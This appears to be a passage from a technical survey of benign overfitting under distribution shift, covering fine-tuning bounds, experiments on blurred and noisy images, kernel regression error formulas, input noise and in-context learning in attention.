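Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this error. Let Σ be the second-moment matrix of the test inputs, w the true coefficient vector and v* the ideal last layer. Let ε be the error in the pretrained features, and c the cosine of the largest angle between the pretrained feature space and the directions orthogonal to the fine-tuning inputs. At every point during training, the square root of the test error is at least

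√λ_min(Σ) · [ (c/√k) · min(a, a²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ],

where a² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²| measures how far the initial last layer v₀ is from the ideal one. If one adds a third, irrelevant input so that the theorem applies, it guarantees an error of at least 0.06 in the example.

Early stopping cannot avoid the problem, because the bound holds throughout training, though it does reduce the harm from fitting label noise. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the test error from training only the last layer becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning, under mild conditions on the angles between the subspaces. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on the fine-tuning distribution, because it can correct them there.

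The bound also suggests a remedy, which is to train the last layer first and then the whole network. The second stage starts with a suitable v, so it should change the features less. Kumar and colleagues prove that this gives zero test error when the features are perfect, but training only the last layer also does so in that case. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

They tested the three methods on ten shifted image test sets, using ResNet-50 networks and, for ImageNet, a vision transformer. The table shows accuracy on five of the sets, along with the averages.

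| Test images | All layers | Last layer only | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (close copy of CIFAR-10) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| STL, after training on CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Photographs, clip art and paintings, after sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| New subtypes of 17 animal categories | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images from other continents | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
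| Average over ten shifted sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average on the fine-tuning distributions | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Full fine-tuning beat last-layer training only on the two test sets that closely reproduce the original benchmarks. The two-stage method had the highest average in both settings, although on one shifted set it scored 0.9 points below last-layer training, within the reported uncertainty. Full fine-tuning with early stopping still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for last-layer training, even when the researchers used accuracy on the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

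Measurements of the features only partly support the explanation. On the animal images, full fine-tuning moved the features of images from the fine-tuning distribution by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. In the linear model, features orthogonal to the fine-tuning data would not move at all, so the difference is in the predicted direction but small. Training the last layer first had a much clearer effect, reducing both distances by a factor of nearly 20.

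The advantage of last-layer training also depended on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted animal images, while last-layer training reached 66%.

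## Tests on kernels, neural networks and images

Most of the theorems so far concern models that are linear in fixed features, with inputs from simple distributions. Experiments on image data and trained networks can test whether errors rise and fall under the shifts that the linear theory identifies. But such agreement doesn't show that the theory explains the errors unless other evidence links them to noise stored in low-variance directions.

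### Blurred and noisy photographs

Mallinar and colleagues fitted minimum-norm interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have 3,072 pixel values each. They flipped some of the training labels and tested on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. The data violate two assumptions of the paper's theorems, because the labels do not follow a linear model and the corrupted images' covariance has different eigenvectors from the source covariance.

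Blur lowered the variance of the images, and accuracy improved. Pixel noise raised the variance in the minor directions, and accuracy fell.

The blur result is good evidence for the mechanism. Blurring is a linear filter C, so the model's prediction on a blurred image, β̂ᵀCx, equals the prediction on the sharp image x by a model with coefficients Cᵀβ̂. Blurring the test images therefore has the same effect as shrinking the model's coefficients on fine detail, where photographs vary least. Principal component regression does roughly the same thing during training. Accuracy should improve only if the fine-detail coefficients contain more fitted noise than useful signal.

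Image corruption is not exactly a covariate shift, because a blurred image keeps the label of the sharp one. Suppose the filter multiplies the input by b along an axis with variance λ_i. Under covariate shift, the squared error along that axis would be b²λ_i(β̂_i − β_i)², which is zero at b = 0. Under corruption, it is λ_i(bβ̂_i − β_i)², which equals the whole signal λ_iβ_i² at b = 0. Blur can therefore cause error that the change in covariance does not account for.

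### Blur and noise together

To test a mixed shift, Mallinar and colleagues applied both filters to the test images, in either order and at five severities. The filtered images have less variance than the source images in the major directions and more in the minor ones. They trained on 500 or 2,000 images and averaged the results over 50 runs. With 500 training images, error was lower on the filtered images than on the clean ones. With 2,000, the added variance in the minor directions raised the error, even in one case where the increase in variance was small.

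The paper's main text labels the 500-image case mildly overparameterized and the 2,000-image case severely so, but the figure caption reverses the labels. The caption agrees with the paper's definition, which compares n/R_k with k/n. Their ratio, n²/(kR_k), is 16 times as large with 2,000 images as with 500, so the 2,000-image case is the mild one, and both results are in the predicted direction.

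Another test added noise only to the high-variance directions of blurred images, which gives the opposite mixed shift. The results also matched the classification.

The theorem does not cover these images because it requires an effective rank above n, and image variances fall too steeply for that. Even if the minor variances were all equal, R_k could not exceed 3,072, so n/R_k would be at least 0.65 with 2,000 images. Mallinar and colleagues instead chose k by judgement, taking enough directions to capture the signal.

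### Trained networks on Gaussian inputs

Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on 200 Gaussian samples until the training error fell below 0.000005. The inputs had 20 or 2,000 dimensions, the hidden layers had 512 or 2,048 units, and the label noise variance ranged from 0.5 to 2. Each point is an average of 20 runs.

The source variance along axis i was 1/(i ln³(i + 1)). A target meant to be beneficial replaced ln³ with ln⁴, and one meant to be malignant replaced it with ln². The beneficial target therefore had less variance than the source, and the malignant target more, in every direction except the first.

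The table compares the networks' ranking with a linear model's error from label noise on the same data, calculated from the earlier formulas. The linear model is the minimum-norm interpolator at 2,000 dimensions and ordinary least squares at 20.

| Input dimensions | Linear model: source | Beneficial target | Malignant target | Networks, lowest error first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.7σ² | 0.2σ² | 3σ² | Beneficial, source, malignant |
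| 20 | 0.11σ² | 0.06σ² | 0.25σ² | Source, beneficial, malignant |

With 2,000 dimensions, the networks rank the three distributions in the same order as the linear interpolator. With 20 dimensions, they do worse on both targets than on the source, although the beneficial target would halve the error of least squares. Changing the hidden width does not affect either pattern. A network with 20 inputs and 2,048 units per hidden layer has more than four million weights for 200 samples, but it does not behave like the linear interpolator.

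The 2,000-dimensional experiment isolates fitted noise very well. The true coefficients have length 1 and no preferred direction, so the signal contributes only about 0.002 to the variance of the labels. With so little signal, always predicting zero would beat the linear interpolator on all three distributions. The experiment therefore supports the predicted ordering of noise errors, but it can't show that a network keeps a useful signal under a shift. Overfitting also isn't benign here, because this source spectrum approaches the benign limit very slowly.

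### Input dimension against parameter count

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that networks resemble the linear interpolator only when the input dimension exceeds the number of samples. A likely reason is that with more dimensions than samples, a linear function can fit every noisy label. They cite earlier work in which gradient descent on two-layer networks tended to produce nearly linear decision boundaries in very high dimensions. With fewer dimensions than samples, no linear function can fit all the noise, so the network's fitted function has to bend around individual training points. Its errors then depend on where the test inputs lie as well as on their variance along each axis. The beneficial target raises the variance of the strongest direction by 44%, which may put more test inputs where there is little training data to constrain the fit.

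Most deep learning models have more parameters than training samples, but their inputs have fewer dimensions than there are samples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets on it to interpolation, and the networks did better on clean test images than on blurred or noisy ones, as in the 20-dimensional experiment. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 was 84.8% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 69.3% under Gaussian blur, and between 69% and 74% under four other kinds of blur. A good image classifier uses edges and textures, so blur removes useful signal as well as the effect of any stored noise.

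The theory without covariate shift has a similar restriction. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) lists the proofs of benign overfitting for nonlinear classification networks and notes that they all require more input dimensions than training samples. In one dimension, the known results for ReLU networks show tempered overfitting.

High dimension is not strictly necessary, however. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves that finite two-layer networks can make both training error and excess risk as small as desired in a fixed dimension, when inputs lie on a sphere and labels are bounded. The initialization makes some neurons active only on a very small cap of the sphere, whose size depends on a parameter a. These neurons fit the remaining noise with narrow spikes, whose root-mean-square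 size on a new input is at most √(naᵈ⁻¹). With d = 3, n = 1,000 and a = 0.001, this bound is about 0.03.

If no input is more than W times as likely under the target as under the source, the shift increases the mean squared size of such spikes by at most a factor of W. Making the caps smaller can offset any fixed W. This argument gives no such limit for noise stored in the linear model's million weak directions, because even a modest increase in every variance makes the density ratio unbounded.

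Experiments on noisy labels in larger networks are harder to interpret. Sanyal and colleagues found an inverse relation between source and target accuracy on images, but it required spurious correlations as well as fitted label noise, so it only resembles the linear effect.

### An error formula for kernels

Kernel regression is ridge regression on features that a similarity function K(x, x′), the kernel, defines implicitly. With the neural tangent kernel, it also describes very wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive its average target error for any kernel and any pair of input distributions.

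The first step is to decompose the kernel on the source distribution as

K(x, x′) = Σ_i η_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′),

where the functions φ_i are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 on the source. They take the place of the input axes, and the η_i take the place of the source variances. Write the true function as Σ_i a_iφ_i. The overlap matrix describes the shift:

O_ij = average of φ_i(x)φ_j(x) over the target.

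Without a shift, O is the identity. As in the linear theory, the fit learns a fraction f_i = η_i/(η_i + κ) of each component, where κ = τ + κ(Σ_i f_i)/n. Let m be the missed signal, with entries (1 − f_i)a_i. After collecting terms, the formula becomes

excess risk = mᵀOm + v(σ² + mᵀm),  with v = Σ_i O_ii f_i² / (n − Σ_i f_i²).

For a linear kernel, O_ii is the variance ratio μ_i/λ_i, and the expression is the one Patil and colleagues prove for ridge regression. The general version relies on the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, and on treating the fitted function as Gaussian.

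A shift helps if it moves test inputs to places where the missed components are small or cancel. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 handwritten 8s and 9s. They used gradient descent on the formula to reweight the test images, first to minimize the predicted error and then to maximize it. The images and their labels stayed the same, so this is a true covariate shift on real data. Averaged over 35 trials, the errors of kernel regression and of three-layer networks with 2,000 units per layer followed the predicted curves.

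The match is strong evidence for the formula in wide networks that behave like kernels. It is weaker evidence about stored label noise, because the clean digit labels mainly test the terms for missed signal. The reweighting also used the labels, so the experiment shows that helpful shifts exist but not that they are common.

Mismatched training data can help too. In one of the paper's linear examples, the target has variance 1 in all 120 directions, but 99.5% of the signal lies in the first 40. Suppose the training inputs vary equally in only the first M directions. With no label noise, almost no penalty and n at most M, the error relative to always predicting zero is

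1 − (n/M) × (share of the signal in those M directions).

With 30 samples, this is 0.75 if the training inputs match the target, 0.50 at M = 60 and 0.25 at M = 40. The gain comes from using the few samples to estimate fewer coefficients. With more data, M = 40 becomes a disadvantage because the model can never learn the last 0.5% of the signal.

The kernel formula requires the functions φ_i, which take a lot of computation for large datasets. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) approximate these functions by polynomials of the inputs, using only the data covariance and a polynomial decomposition of the true function. This method predicts learning curves on several image datasets, and small networks that learn features also learn the polynomials in the predicted order. Because these results are for training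 and test data from the same distribution, they make a covariance-based theory of shifts on real images more plausible but don't test one.

### Noise in the inputs

Measurement noise often affects inputs rather than labels. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) studies a linear model trained on noisy inputs with clean labels. The clean inputs lie in a fixed r-dimensional subspace, while the noise is equally strong in all d dimensions. When the label is the clean input itself, the model is a denoiser.

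In the overparameterized case, the model misses a fraction η²/(s_i² + η²) of the signal along direction i, where η² is the expected squared length of the training noise in one input and s_i² is the summed squared size of the clean training data along that direction. Input noise thus acts as a ridge penalty. For a single output, the variance is

(η_test²/d) · φ/(φ − 1) · Σ_i β_i² s_i²/(s_i² + η²),

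with φ = d/n as before. The clean test inputs do not appear in it. If they shift within the subspace, only the bias changes, by an amount that Kausik and colleagues bound through the differences in mean and covariance. Stronger noise in the test inputs, on the other hand, raises the variance in proportion to η_test², much as a spread shift does in the linear theory.

The relative excess error over the linear model that minimises the expected training error tends to 1/(φ − 1). Overfitting is therefore tempered at any fixed φ, with an excess of 100% at φ = 2 and 10% at φ = 11. This limit assumes that the average squared length of the clean training inputs shrinks as n grows, though not too quickly. If that average stays constant, an additional constant appears.

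Kausik and colleagues trained on CIFAR images and tested on CIFAR, STL10 (similar objects) and SVHN (house numbers), averaging over at least 200 trials. They first projected all images onto the leading 25 to 150 principal components of the training set. The formula's error averaged under 1%, which strongly supports it for inputs that were not constructed to be Gaussian or independent. But the projection removes any shift of the clean images into directions in which the training images vary less. Without the projection, the predictions were noticeably off, although the curves kept their shape.

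### Attention

Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, prove that simplified linear transformers can memorise such examples, including those with wrong labels, and still classify new ones almost optimally. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) proves a related result for an attention layer trained with gradient descent on noisy labels.

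When the inputs shift, however, attention can fail for a reason unrelated to fitted noise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the error of an optimal linear attention model after a change in input covariance. Suppose the pretraining inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and both the examples and the query later have variance s. With unlimited examples, the prediction is s times the correct value, so the error is (s − 1)² times that of predicting zero. If the variance doubles, the model does no better than predicting zero. Least squares fitted to the same examples would avoid this error because it uses their actual covariance, while the attention weights still contain the covariance from pretraining.

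*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds that an approximation of softmax attention has the same sensitivity to covariance but is robust to a change in the mean, because it centres its inputs. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that standard transformers perform almost perfectly on the training distribution but decline abruptly under moderate shifts. One cause it identifies is that attention can concentrate on a small part of the prompt, so the model uses fewer of the examples it needs to adapt.
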